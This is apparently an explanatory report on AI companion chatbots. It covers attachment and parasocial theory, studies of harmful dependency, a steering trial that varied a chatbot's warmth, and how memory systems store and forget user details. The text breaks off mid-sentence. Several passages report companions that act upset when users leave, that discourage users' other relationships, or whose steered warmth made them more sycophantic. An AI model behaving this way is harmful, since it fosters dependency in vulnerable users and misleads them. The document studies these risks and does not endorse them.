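# Designing AI memory and continuity to avoid harmful dependency

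## Attachment, one-sided bonds and dependency

Companion chatbots, such as Replika and Character.AI, are used mainly for friendship, romance or emotional support. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) puts Character.AI alone at 20 million monthly users in 2025. Many people use general assistants such as ChatGPT for the same purpose. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) cites polling in which 27 percent of Americans used chatbots for personal matters such as relationship advice, romantic chat or social connection. Three features of these products are relevant to how attached people become: they use information from earlier conversations in later ones (cross-session memory), they answer at any hour, and they present a persona, a character whose name, tone and habits stay much the same from day to day. Some users come to rely on a chatbot in ways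 that harm them, and the company behind it can change or withdraw it at any time.

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a woman who lives alone subscribes to Replika and has talked to the same companion most nights for a year. The app has stored her sister's name and the job interview she was dreading, so the companion brings up both. It replies even at three in the morning. In February 2023, after Italy's data protection authority raises concerns about risks to minors, Replika's owner, Luka, releases an update that abruptly removes erotic roleplay, including for adults outside Italy. The companion still mentions her sister, but its replies are now short and it deflects affection it used to return.

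The woman is fictional, but the update really happened. Boles reports that users told one another on Reddit that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". Poonsiriwong and colleagues list harsher words, including "hollow" and "lobotomized". Most of these people knew they were talking to software. Two bodies of psychological theory might explain the reaction, one about the people we go to for comfort and the other about performers and characters who do not know we exist.

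### Attachment theory

John Bowlby (1907–1990), a British psychoanalyst, wanted to know why infants cry, cling and search frantically when they lose sight of a parent. Psychoanalysts of his day saw this behaviour as an immature defence against emotional pain. Bowlby pointed out that many other young mammals do the same, and proposed that the behaviour evolved because human infants cannot feed or protect themselves, so those who stayed close to a caregiver were more likely to survive. *Adult Attachment Theory and Research*, a University of Illinois overview of the field, traces how the theory developed from this idea.

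Fraley and Shaver (2000), in *Adult Romantic Attachment*, describe Bowlby's attachment behavioural system as a control system, rather like a thermostat, whose set goal is closeness to a caregiver. The child keeps checking whether the caregiver is nearby, accessible and attentive, and plays and explores as long as this is so. If it is not, or if illness or danger threatens, the child looks around, calls, follows or clings until closeness returns or exhaustion sets in. The closeness can be psychological as well as physical, which is why a phone call can settle an anxious adult.

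Four signs mark an attachment. The person tries to stay close to the attachment figure (proximity maintenance) and goes to the figure for comfort when ill, frightened or upset (safe haven). The figure's availability gives the person enough confidence to work, explore and deal with other people (secure base). The figure's absence or loss causes sadness, anxiety and longing for the figure's return (separation distress).

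The American psychologist Mary Ainsworth, Bowlby's colleague, made the definition stricter in *Attachments Beyond Infancy* (1989). She defined an affectional bond as a lasting tie to a partner who matters as a unique individual and whom nobody else can replace. An attachment is an affectional bond in which the person also seeks security from the partner. She added that some attached people never find this security.

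Ainsworth also showed that attachment differs from person to person. In a laboratory procedure called the strange situation, she and her students separated 12-month-old infants from a parent and then reunited them. About 60 percent were upset at the parting and easily comforted afterwards, a pattern she called secure. Up to 20 percent became extremely distressed and were hard to soothe, as if they wanted both to be comforted and to punish the parent (anxious-resistant). Another 20 percent or so showed little distress and avoided the parent on return (avoidant). Secure infants tended to have responsive parents, while the parents of infants in the two insecure groups were often insensitive, rejecting or inconsistent.

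In 1987 Cindy Hazan and Phillip Shaver applied the idea to adult romance. They asked adults to choose which of three paragraphs best described them in close relationships, and the adults split in roughly the same proportions as the infants had. Researchers have since replaced the three types with two scales. People high in attachment anxiety worry about whether a partner is available and really cares. People high in attachment avoidance prefer not to confide in others or rely on them. A secure adult scores low on both. Childhood attachment does not determine adult attachment. The University of Illinois overview cites a single study that followed people from the strange situation to their romantic relationships twenty years later, and it found a correlation of only .17 between attachment at the two ages.

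### Parasocial bonds and parasocial breakup

Donald Horton and R. Richard Wohl described a different sort of tie in a 1956 essay in the journal *Psychiatry*. They observed that radio and television hosts speak as though to a friend, and that audiences respond as though to one. They called this para-social interaction. AURA Lab's *Parasocial interaction* gives the example of a viewer who talks back to a nightly newsreader, misses the newsreader during holidays and may grieve when the newsreader retires, although the two have never met. Horton and Wohl described the interaction but ran no experiments. Hollett's *Oprah Winfrey* quotes the core of their description, that the interaction is "one-sided, non-dialectical, and controlled by the performer". By "non-dialectical" they meant that it has no real give and take.

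Nearly fifty years later, researchers began to ask what happens when such a bond ends, which they called parasocial breakup. Cohen (2004), in *Parasocial break-up from favorite television characters*, asked 381 Israeli adults how they would react if their favourite characters went off the air. They expected to feel much as people do after a real relationship ends. Those with stronger bonds expected to feel worse, and viewers with an anxious attachment style expected the worst reactions. These were predictions, and people may overestimate how badly they will take a loss.

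Keren Eyal and Jonathan Cohen surveyed 279 students about a week after the last episode of the American comedy *Friends* aired in 2004. According to Inverse's *People Can't Cope With a TV Series Finale for This Psychological Reason*, distress was greater among students who watched and enjoyed the show more, were lonelier, or had a stronger bond with a favourite character.

Gerace (2024), in *When TV neighbours become good friends*, used Eyal and Cohen's scale to measure distress among 1,289 fans of the Australian soap opera *Neighbours* soon after it ended in 2022. Fans rated 13 statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), including one that they felt more lonely now that their favourite character was off the air. The mean total was 44.95 out of 65, or about 3.5 per statement, so the average fan leaned towards distress but didn't endorse it strongly. The closeness and empathy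 fans felt for their favourite character predicted distress far better than anything else Gerace measured, including how big a fan they considered themselves.

That average comes from a devoted group. Gerace recruited through fan pages, and two in five respondents had watched for all 37 years. Writing in The Conversation, he reported that *Neighbours* fans felt a greater loss than the *Friends* students had, and suggested that devotion and decades of viewing might explain it. He surveyed people only once, so his data can't show how long the feelings lasted. Nor can the scores show that losing a soap character hurts as much as losing a person. Gerace judged that questionnaires about real bereavement did not suit the case and wrote his own grief items, so there is no common scale for comparing the two.

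*Farewell on screen* compares definite, temporary and uncertain breakups between viewers and characters in five television series, including *Bridgerton* and *Peaky Blinders*. Stronger bonds were associated with more distress in all three types of breakup. The Replika subscriber's situation is close to an uncertain breakup, since her companion is still on her phone and the company might reverse the update.

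### How well the two theories fit a chatbot

Horton and Wohl's description only partly fits a chatbot. A chatbot offers give and take that a newsreader with a million viewers cannot, because it responds to what the user has just typed, uses her name and adjusts its tone to her mood. But it has no needs of its own, whatever its replies suggest, so only the user has anything at stake. Like the performer's audience, she does not control the relationship, but here the control belongs to a company she never talks to.

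Scholars disagree about whether AI companions reciprocate. Poonsiriwong and colleagues call bonds with them fundamentally parasocial because the companion cannot genuinely reciprocate. Julian De Freitas, who studies consumer psychology at Harvard Business School, distinguishes companions from celebrities and objects because companions do reciprocate. The dispute is largely about what "reciprocate" means. A chatbot does reciprocate in the sense of responding to a particular person, but its replies are not evidence that it cares what happens to that person.

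In Ainsworth's account of attachment, an affectional bond belongs to the individual and not to the pair, so a user can be attached to something that is not attached to her. Fraley and Shaver speculate that the attachment system stays active in human adults and switches on readily in situations that resemble early care, such as caring and contingent interactions, where each response depends on what the other has just done. A well-tuned chatbot provides many interactions of this kind, which is another reason to take the possibility of attachment seriously.

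De Freitas (2026) makes the fullest case in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, arguing first that users of companion apps show all four signs of attachment. The HBS AI Institute's summary of the paper, *The Attachment Science Behind AI Companions*, describes some of the evidence. In a study of 14 Replika users, people kept the companion close by making it part of their lunch breaks and bedtime, sometimes for hours. In another study, Replika users rated their companion as closer than every human relationship except one with a family member. Users of a general-purpose assistant ranked it below their human relationships.

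In his second step, De Freitas compares AI companions with objects, celebrities, pets and other humans, and asks which of them have the features that should intensify attachment. Companions combine instant access, personal and empathetic replies, steady affirmation and little risk of rejection, which the other targets offer only separately or in weaker form. He concludes that companions are "hyper attachment objects" that in some respects exceed a human partner.

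The third step, the most original, concerns caregiving. Psychologists treat the drive to look after someone as a separate system from the drive to seek comfort. In Ainsworth's account, a mother's bond to her baby is not normally an attachment, because she does not rely on the child for her own security. Adult partners usually alternate between the two roles. De Freitas points out that companion apps also invite users into both roles, because the chatbot comforts them and acts as though it has feelings that need looking after. A user may then keep using the app as much from a sense of duty as for comfort. In *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025) raise a related worry about companions that behave like anxiously attached partners and discourage users' other relationships.

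The evidence makes this argument plausible for some users of companion apps, though De Freitas himself calls the existing findings scattered. Fourteen interviews can show that a pattern exists but not how common it is. A closeness rating measures how people rank a relationship, not what they use it for.

Most of the case against applying attachment theory to chatbots comes from standards Fraley and Shaver set for human couples, long before chatbots of this kind existed. They complained that researchers often assume any relationship past a certain length is an attachment and rarely check. They wrote that the best candidate for an attachment is a relationship that serves as a target for closeness, a safe haven and a secure base all at once. This is a demanding test for a chatbot. Users who talk to a companion every night and turn to it when upset meet the first two conditions. The third requires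 that the companion make them more willing to do other things, and heavy use could just as well be a sign that it makes them less willing.

In the research that Fraley and Shaver review, romantic attachments took about two years on average to develop, but many people who describe deep feelings for a chatbot have used it for a few months. They may be infatuated or comforted without yet being attached in the technical sense. However, the two-year figure comes from young adults in human relationships, and attachment might form faster with a partner who is available around the clock.

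Users' distress after an AI update is weaker evidence of attachment than it may seem. Some researchers treat prolonged distress after a loss as the best marker of attachment, but Fraley and Shaver object that anxious people suffer more at any separation, so this marker would wrongly make them seem more attached than secure people. Television viewers also report breakup distress over characters who never offered them a safe haven, which is another reason for caution.

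The distressed users' complaints are more telling. They said their companion had become someone else and longed to have the old one back, whereas a user who wanted only pleasant conversation could have moved to a rival app. This fits Ainsworth's definition, which requires an attachment figure to be irreplaceable. Some users do seem to form attachments to chatbots, while many others form a weaker bond, and researchers have to test for the difference user by user.

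The parasocial account still better explains who holds power in these relationships. Poonsiriwong and colleagues call AI companions precarious attachment figures because a model update can change their personality and a business decision can end them, both without the user's consent. De Freitas connects this precariousness to the quality of the attachment. He expects users to become anxious when an abrupt update turns a reliable companion into an inconsistently responsive one. Ainsworth's research also linked inconsistent care to insecurity in infants.

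### Attachment, reliance and harmful dependency

Bowlby chose the word "attachment" in 1958 partly to distinguish it from dependency, though everyday speech treats the two as much the same. Ainsworth (1969) explained in *Object Relations, Dependency, and Attachment* that "dependency" suggested helplessness and immaturity, a state that a healthy child outgrows. The term was also unspecific, because a dependent person wants help, attention or approval, and it matters little who provides it. An attachment is to one particular figure, lasts through absence, and can form at any age. Ainsworth also noted that children's attachments develop alongside the skills that make them independent.

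Attachment does a great deal of good in many relationships and is not harmful in itself. *The relationship between attachment and mental health at work* explains that the more support people feel they have, the more autonomous they can become, which psychologists call the "dependency paradox". *Enhancing the “Broaden and Build” Cycle of Attachment Security in Adulthood* also links a secure base to the freedom to explore, learn and get on with others. De Freitas told Boles that attachment to an AI is likewise "not problematic per se" and can make a person more resilient. The main risk he sees is that the company's actions may hurt an attached user.

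Harmful dependency is reliance that a person finds hard to stop and that either brings no lasting benefit, does damage, or displaces human relationships. Difficulty in stopping is not enough on its own, since most people would also find it hard to leave their spouse or go without their glasses.

Three invented users illustrate the differences between attachment, ordinary reliance and harmful dependency. A widower talks to the same companion every evening and misses it badly when the service goes down for a day. The talks steady him, and he has started going back to his choir. He is attached, and nothing suggests harm. An accountant drafts all her letters with ChatGPT and would be annoyed to lose it, but she would readily switch to a competitor. This is ordinary reliance. A student chats with a companion until four in the morning, has tried several times to cut down, feels no better for it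 and no longer answers his friends' messages. He meets the definition of harmful dependency. He may also be attached to the companion, but not if any other chatbot would do.

Real cases are harder to classify. Poonsiriwong and colleagues quote a married father who played a prince in a chat app, with a female knight as his protector. The game gave him peace and comfort, but he was spending more and more time in it and thinking about it constantly, so he deleted the app. Afterwards he felt empty and broken. His reliance was drawing him away from his family, yet he ended it by his own decision. A clinician might reasonably say his attachment was turning into a harmful dependency when he stopped. His grief does not settle whether it was, because people also grieve for relationships that did them good.

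The student's inability to stop, despite being no happier for carrying on, seems irrational until one separates liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the drive to seek it again. The two usually go together, but the neuroscientists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson distinguished them in research on reward and addiction. Rats that had lost almost all their dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, stopped seeking food but still liked sugar, making the usual facial expressions of pleasure when experimenters put it in their mouths. Berridge and Robinson argued that the opposite happens in addiction, where users crave a drug more and more but enjoy it no more than before, and often less.

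A chatbot user can also come to want conversations he no longer enjoys. In the first weeks, the student enjoys talking to the chatbot. Months later, he opens the app by reflex whenever he is bored or uneasy, and feels flat when he closes it. Wanting is also different from missing someone. The widower misses his companion during an outage because he values that particular companion, whereas the student may feel drawn to the app without being fond of the character in it. A company that only asks users how much they enjoyed a conversation would measure liking but not wanting, and could overlook the student's problem.

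## How attachment to a chatbot forms and when it becomes dependency

Someone who becomes attached to a chatbot probably did not set out to find a companion. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 2,028 British adults, a third of whom had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year. Of that third, 68 percent had used general assistants such as ChatGPT, and 5 percent had used dedicated companion products.

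People on companion platforms often say they came for something other than companionship. In *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked 1,131 American adults why they mainly used Character.AI. Only 11.8 percent chose companionship rather than entertainment, productivity or curiosity. But when asked to describe their most-used chatbot in their own words, 51 percent used terms such as "friend", "companion" or "romantic partner". Some of them meant a role in a story, but many had drifted into a more personal relationship than they came for.

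### From first use to preference

People first open a chatbot for homework, out of curiosity or during a difficult time. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 American users of companion chatbots for *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*. Many had started using them after a bereavement or breakup, or while lonely, according to the Finnish research institute HIIT's account of the project, *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*.

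At some point the user tells the chatbot something private, which is easier than telling a person because nobody is there to look shocked. The chatbot replies at once, responds to what the user said and sounds sympathetic. The user feels understood and says more the next time. Psychologists call a similar process between people social penetration, in which two people grow closer by revealing more and more private things to each other. With a chatbot, only the user reveals anything, since any private life the chatbot describes is invented.

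With repeated use, the user starts going to the chatbot first when upset, and then comparing people with it. According to HIIT, Talayeh Aledavood, one of Yuan's co-authors, argues that a companion's unfailing support "quietly raises the perceived cost of human relationships", which are unpredictable and take effort.

Many users never become attached to a chatbot. Attachment stops developing if the replies do not feel understanding. In a 2021 study by Croes and Antheunis, 118 people had seven five-minute chats over three weeks with Mitsuku, an older rule-based chatbot. Over time, they liked it less, told it less about themselves and did not come to see it as a friend.

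*How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025) combined earlier researchers' ideas into a four-step sequence and tested it on 303 American users of Replika and Character.AI. In this sequence, the user forms a picture of what the chatbot is and can do, begins to feel a parasocial bond with it, engages with it and discloses more, and becomes more attached and more dependent. Mediation analysis, which tests whether one variable is linked to another through those in between, supported nearly every version of the sequence. The most consistent predictors were how capable of thinking and acting the user believed the chatbot to be, how strong the parasocial bond was, and how much the user engaged. Believing that the chatbot had feelings was not a consistent predictor.

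A single survey cannot establish the order of events because all the answers come from the same moment. When Hwang and colleagues swapped the two middle links, about half of the paths stopped being statistically significant, which favours their original order but does not prove it.

They then gave 110 of these users a new chatbot built on GPT-4.1, whose instructions contained little more than a statement that it was an AI companion. It could draw on earlier sessions. Participants talked to it once a week for four weeks and rated it on the same scales they had used for their own companions. Its ratings fell further behind those of their own companions on 16 of 22 measures in the second week, but the gap narrowed in the third and fourth weeks. By the end, participants' average attachment to the new chatbot was not significantly lower than their attachment to their own companions.

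There are reasons to discount how alarmingly fast this looks. The participants already had companions, and their ratings of their existing companion strongly predicted their ratings of the new one, so they seem to have brought a way of relating to chatbots with them. Twenty-six of the 110 dropped out, and if they were the least impressed, the average would have risen even if nobody grew closer to the chatbot. Some measures stayed clearly lower to the end, including how irreplaceable the chatbot seemed and how troubled participants expected to be without it. By Ainsworth's test of irreplaceability, four sessions produced rapport but not much attachment.

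### Why the bond feels mutual

Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, examined how teenagers describe the process. They collected 895,600 posts from 260 Reddit communities, searched them for terms related to attachment, distress and overuse, and used a language model to pick out those probably written by 13- to 17-year-olds. They analysed 17,053 quotations from 3,930 posts.

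One proposal is that a chatbot seems to give something back when it has three components, which roughly match availability, memory and persona. The first is a responsive present, in which the chatbot responds to the user's current problem right away. The second is a shared past, which builds up because the chatbot keeps earlier conversations and a familiar way of speaking. The third is a social other, meaning that the chatbot's stable name, character and apparent feelings make it seem like someone. ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s, could reply but built up no history with its users, whereas current companions combine all three.

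Many of the accounts begin with users feeling relieved that they could say things to the chatbot without a real person judging them, and without waiting for a parent, a friend or an appointment. This combination appeals strongly to a teenager who needs help but also wants independence from adults. Users then start to expect more of real people. One wrote that the chatbot provided most of what they wanted, and that real people now found it harder to measure up.

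Some users also came to feel responsible for the chatbot. One felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because it seemed to hurt the chatbot, even though the user knew the chatbot was not real. Some characters encourage this by acting upset when the user says they will be away. These cases fit De Freitas's argument that companions invite users to look after them.

The accounts begin to resemble harmful dependency when the chatbot takes the place of other things and the user cannot cut back. One user talked to it almost every day while giving up sleep, schoolwork and contact with people. Another kept using it instead of revising, even though exams were close. A third did well in several hard classes but took no pleasure in doing so, because they were thinking about the chatbot while the teacher spoke. Neither the third user's grades nor their hours of use would have revealed the problem.

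These posts cannot show how common any of this is, because the search favoured posts about problems. The people who wrote them were also not confirmed to be teenagers. The model that sorted the posts was correct about 91 percent of the time in a check of 1,000, but it inferred age from clues such as mentions of school and parents.

### A trial that varied the chatbot's warmth

To learn how a chatbot's behaviour affects people, researchers have to vary that behaviour and hold everything else constant. Kirk and colleagues did this for relationship-seeking behaviour, meaning a model's displays of warmth, feeling, self-disclosure and personal investment in the user.

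They controlled it with a steering vector. As a language model processes text, each of its layers represents the text as long lists of numbers called activations. Kirk and colleagues took Llama-3.1-70B, an openly available model from Meta, and trained one further list of numbers, *v*, on thousands of paired replies, one relationship-seeking and one relationship-avoiding. Adding *v* to the activations at one layer makes the first kind of reply more likely, and subtracting it makes the second kind more likely. If *h* stands for the original activations, the steered model uses

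*h′ = h + λv*

where λ sets the strength. The trial used five settings. At λ = 1 the model was at its warmest, at 0 it behaved as usual, and at −1 it was cold and formal. The values −0.5 and 0.5 lay between.

Written instructions to be warm or cold would have been simpler than steering the model, but participants could have overridden them by asking the chatbot to talk like a close friend. In simulated tests of such requests, models that relied on written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale, while strongly steered models barely changed. A preliminary study with 297 people confirmed that replies seemed steadily more relationship-seeking at higher steering settings and stayed coherent.

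The main trial ran in spring 2025 with the 2,028 British adults from the survey, a sample that matched the census on age, gender and race. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned each person to one of the five settings. They also randomised whether the person discussed emotional and personal topics or debated UK policy, and whether the chatbot had a memory of earlier conversations. Participants were paid to talk to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. About nine in ten of those who began completed the final session. A separate group of 1,506 people had one session and answered a follow-up survey about a month later.

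To measure liking, Kirk and colleagues asked participants after each conversation to rate how engaging and likeable the chatbot was, from 0 to 100. To measure separation distress, which they treated as a sign of wanting, they asked participants every Friday to rate their agreement with statements including "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week".

People at first found the relationship-seeking models more engaging, scoring them 11 points higher than the relationship-avoiding ones in the first session. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because participants found the relationship-seeking models slightly less engaging than before and the relationship-avoiding ones more engaging. They never found the relationship-seeking models more helpful.

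By contrast, separation distress rose by about 2 points a week across the whole trial, somewhat faster with the warmer models, and averaged 6 points higher with relationship-seeking models. Most of the rise came in the final week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot. They felt less connected and less understood as the weeks went on. Yet those with relationship-seeking models ended the month about 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, whereas a single session had no such effect a month later. Memory made little difference to most of these outcomes.

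Liking, separation distress and the wish for future companionship all peaked around λ = 0.5 rather than in the warmest model, which put some people off. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the uncanny valley, the discomfort people feel at robots that look almost human. They also scored 100 commercial and open models and placed the typical 2025 release at about λ = 0.28, roughly halfway between the unsteered model and that peak. Scores trended upwards from 2023 to 2025.

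A month of conversations had no measurable effect on people's mental or social health. The relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding groups ended with similar scores on combined scales covering depression, anxiety, loneliness, well-being and social ties. Participants who discussed emotional topics ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who debated policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. Comparison with the single-session group suggests that the policy debaters had improved while the others had stayed the same, so the emotional conversations may have failed to help rather than directly caused harm. That comparison is weaker because the researchers did not assign people to the two studies at random.

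Averages can hide differences between people, so Kirk and colleagues also fitted trend lines to each participant's liking and wanting, then grouped participants by whether each line rose or fell.

| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| **Liking rose** | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| **Liking fell** | 23.0% | 18.1% |

The 23 percent who wanted the chatbot more while liking it less show the pattern that Berridge and Robinson described in addiction. Kirk and colleagues call it a signal that dependency is forming. The pattern was a few percentage points more common with relationship-seeking models than with relationship-avoiding ones.

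The result is best read as an early warning that pleasure and attachment can diverge within a month, even in ordinary adults who talk to a chatbot for ten minutes a day. It does not show that nearly a quarter of users become dependent. The sorting uses only the direction of each line, so a small change counts as much as a large one. Sadness at the end of the week is also closer to missing the chatbot, as the widower does, than to craving it. Most importantly, the trial set the timing and length of the conversations, so it could not show whether anyone would have struggled to stop.

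Steering the model towards warmth also made it more sycophantic, meaning readier to tell users what they wanted to hear. Participants may therefore have been responding partly to agreement and flattery, as well as to warmth.

### A chatbot against word games

Guingrich and Graziano (2025) reached a more reassuring result in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*. They randomly assigned 183 people either to chat with Replika or to play *New York Times* word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Participants uploaded time-stamped screenshots as proof, and 155 finished the study.

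Four weeks later, 65 people from each group answered a follow-up survey. In the chatbot group, 14 people (22 percent) had kept using the chatbot after the study ended, while 40 (62 percent) in the word-game group had kept playing. Only six people said they were still using Replika. The chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships with family and friends. After one and two weeks, Replika users reported a stronger wish for company, support and someone to talk to than the word-game group did, but the difference was gone by the third week. Guingrich and Graziano interpret this as a wish to connect with other people, although the questions did not specify with whom.

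For most people, then, a companion chatbot seems less compelling than a popular pastime. But continued use is a poor measure of harmful dependency, since many people do a daily crossword for decades without harm. The trial was also too small to detect a rare problem. If one new user in a hundred became dependent, a group of 65 would include no dependent users about half the time.

Differences in design help reconcile the two trials. Kirk and colleagues compared warmer chatbots with colder ones and asked what people intended to do in future. Guingrich and Graziano compared a chatbot with something other than a chatbot and asked what people had actually done. An experiment can raise people's interest in AI companionship without many of them acting on it. Similarly, in a five-week study by Chandra and colleagues (2025), the 89 active users, who talked to general chatbots about personal matters,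 became more attached to the chatbots but not more dependent on them.

### What studies of existing users can show

People in trials use a chatbot because a researcher asks them to, and for a few weeks at most. Studies of people who chose their companions and have used them for months are closer to the cases that raise concern, but cause and effect are much harder to establish in them.

In Zhang and colleagues' survey of Character.AI users, those who came mainly for companionship reported lower well-being than those who came for other reasons. So did people who described their chatbot as a companion and, among the 237 participants who donated chat sessions (4,664 in total), those whose transcripts contained more companionship. Among people who named companionship as their main purpose, the link with low well-being was stronger for heavier users and for those who disclosed more, but this pattern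 did not appear with the other measures of companionship. In the survey data overall, more intense use was associated with higher well-being.

People with fewer confidants were more likely to seek companionship from the chatbot and told it more about themselves. The researchers found no sign that this made up for having few confidants.

Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), the university's own account of the study, compares the chatbot to a "social snack", which satisfies briefly without nourishing. Diyi Yang, the computer scientist who led the research, says there that in many cases people "actually feel more lonely engaging with AI". That claim goes beyond the data, because the survey measured each person only once and so could not show whether anyone became lonelier. Unhappy people may simply be more likely to look for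 a companion and confide in it, as the paper acknowledges.

Yuan and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by following people over time. They collected Replika users' public Reddit posts from the year before and the year after each person first posted in a Replika community. The analysis included nearly 2,000 users, according to HIIT. The researchers compared them with users of general chatbots, users of voice assistants such as Alexa, and Redditors who had not posted about AI assistants. They matched people who had previously been similar in how often they posted, what words they used and how many signs of distress they showed.

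They then used difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in the comparison group from the change among Replika users. If posts expressing loneliness rose from 4 to 7 percent among Replika users and from 4 to 5 percent in the comparison group, the estimated effect would be 2 percentage points. Replika users' posts came to include more language about grief and relationships, but also more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts.

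This design accounts for how distressed people were to begin with, so it rules out more explanations than a single survey does, but it cannot rule out an event that coincides with the first post. A man whose wife has just left him may download Replika and write about loneliness in the same month, and he would look like someone Replika had made lonely. People may also have used Replika before their first post, and joined a forum because something had gone wrong with their companion. The researchers identified users from posts made between January 2023 and February 2025, a period that includes Luka's removal of erotic roleplay, so some of the grief may be a reaction to that update rather than an effect of having a companion.

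The two trials show that researchers can randomly assign people to a companion for short, light use under supervision, although Yuan and colleagues argue that random assignment is neither practical nor ethical. Nobody could responsibly assign people to a year of nightly conversations, so the evidence on heavy use will probably remain observational. Researchers can still improve it by measuring mood and chatbot use repeatedly in the same people to see which tends to change first.

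### Who benefits and who is most at risk

The benefits are real but modest and often brief. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people were in a slightly better mood after talking with relationship-seeking models than with relationship-avoiding ones, though this advantage shrank over the month. Several of Yuan and colleagues' interviewees rehearsed difficult conversations, such as one with a supervisor at work, before having them in person.

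Some teenagers in Namvarpour and colleagues' collection did the same with matters they could not yet raise with anyone. One tried out different pronouns in a chat and realised that their assigned gender did not fit. Another practised romantic conversations and found the confidence to tell a crush. In both cases the chatbot helped the user open up to other people or understand themselves better, much as a secure base would. A third had relied on an app to manage their mental health and lost access when the company excluded minors, which suggests that abrupt restrictions can hurt some of the people they are meant to protect.

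It is harder to predict who will be harmed. Guingrich and Graziano found that participants who began with a stronger wish for company and support were more likely to see Replika as humanlike, but lonelier participants were not. Participants who saw it as more humanlike also reported a greater effect on their relationships, which they mostly described as good. A person can be lonely and have given up on company, so the wish to connect may matter more than loneliness itself.

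Guingrich and Graziano also used measures such as loneliness, self-esteem and mental health conditions to identify the 31 most psychologically vulnerable chatbot users, and compared them with the other 47. The vulnerable group reported no greater effect on their relationships. This is weak reassurance, because the groups were small and the question was not about dependency. In the Character.AI survey, users with fewer confidants were more likely to use the chatbot for companionship, but number of confidants, age, gender, relationship status and length of use together explained only about 3 percent of the variation. Single people were, if anything, slightly less likely than those in relationships to name companionship as their main purpose. A company could not reliably use facts like these to identify users at risk.

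How a person uses a chatbot may be more informative. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, participants most often came to want the chatbot more and like it less when a relationship-seeking model was combined with emotional topics, as it typically is in companion apps. Past use also matters. Hwang and colleagues' participants carried their feelings about one chatbot over to the next, so someone who has given up a companion may bond quickly with a replacement.

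Teenagers may be at particular risk because they are still learning to handle disagreement and rejection, and a chatbot that rarely disagrees gives them little practice. But Kirk, Guingrich, Hwang, Zhang and their colleagues all recruited only adults, so their results can't show whether teenagers would respond the same way.

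## How chatbots remember users, and rules for using what is remembered

A language model keeps nothing from one conversation to the next. It writes each reply using only what it learned in training and the context, which is the text it reads before answering. A companion chatbot can ask about a user's sister only because other software saved her name and put it back into the context. The company therefore stores the user's history in a database outside the model, and can edit it, delete it or pass it on to a new model.

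Memory systems store past conversations and pick out small parts of them for each reply. Putting every conversation into the context would be simpler, but a year of nightly chats may not fit, and a model can miss the one relevant line in a very long transcript.

### How a remark becomes a memory

Suppose the widower who talks to the same companion every evening writes in March that his wife, Anna, died in January, that he has stopped going to choir, and that he can't face sorting her clothes. *MemoryBank* (Zhong, Guo and colleagues, 2023) describes an early memory system for companions that shows what might happen to these facts.

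The software first has to select and store what is worth keeping. MemoryBank keeps every exchange with its date and time, and uses a language model to summarise each day's events and, separately, the user's personality and emotions. It then merges the daily summaries into one history and one portrait of the user. Within a few days, the widower's remark is stored in his own words, as a line in the history such as "wife died in January", and perhaps as "grieving and withdrawn" in the portrait. He never called himself withdrawn, but the companion will now read that description before it replies to him.

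To retrieve a memory, the software converts each stored item into a vector, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists. It converts the current conversation in the same way and looks for the closest matches. If the widower writes "I found her scarf today", the search can find his remark about her clothes, even though the two share almost no words. The software adds the matches to the context, along with the overall history and portrait. The widower doesn't see these steps, so the companion seems to him to remember.

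Memories also need updating. The widower goes back to choir in May. If the system only adds memories, it keeps the old statement that he has stopped going alongside the new one, and a search may return either.

MemoryBank also forgets. Its rule is based on the work of Hermann Ebbinghaus, a nineteenth-century German psychologist who found that people lose new information quickly at first and then more slowly, and that going over it again slows the loss:

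*R = e^(−t/S)*

*R* is retention, which starts at 1 and falls towards 0. The time since the system last used the memory is *t*, and *S* is the memory's strength, which starts at 1. Each recall adds 1 to *S* and resets *t* to 0. The lower *R* falls, the more likely the system is to forget the memory.

Zhong and colleagues do not give a unit for *t*. *Embedded AI Companion System on Edge Devices* (2026), which adopts the rule, measures *t* in days and drops any memory whose retention falls below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.1, for example, a fact never recalled has a retention of 0.37 after one day and is dropped after 2.3 days. A fact recalled four times has a strength of 5 and lasts 11.5 days from the last recall.

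The rule depends on how often the system uses a memory, regardless of how much the memory matters to the user. On these numbers, the companion could forget Anna's death within three days if nothing the widower wrote brought it up, but would remember a nickname it used every night. A painful memory that the system kept retrieving by mistake would become harder for it to forget. Zhong and colleagues call the rule exploratory and highly simplified.

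MemoryBank's designers tested it by having ChatGPT play 15 users over ten days of conversation, then asking 194 questions about those conversations. Finding the right memory did not guarantee a right answer. In English, a version built on the small open model ChatGLM retrieved the relevant memory for 81 percent of questions but scored only 0.44 out of 1 for correctness. The version built on ChatGPT retrieved it for 76 percent but scored 0.72. These questions tested recall, so the results do not show whether the forgetting rule improves a companion. The designers of the embedded system did not simulate the passage of time in their tests either.

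### A memory system built around emotion

*ZifaMem* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that the company ZifaCorp built for "emotional continuity", which includes remembering how a relationship has felt. The system summarises each session and saves the summary to long-term memory if its importance score is at least 0.5 or the session contained an emotional peak. The widower's conversation in March would probably qualify even if he never returned to the subject.

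When the user writes again, ZifaMem ranks candidate memories by

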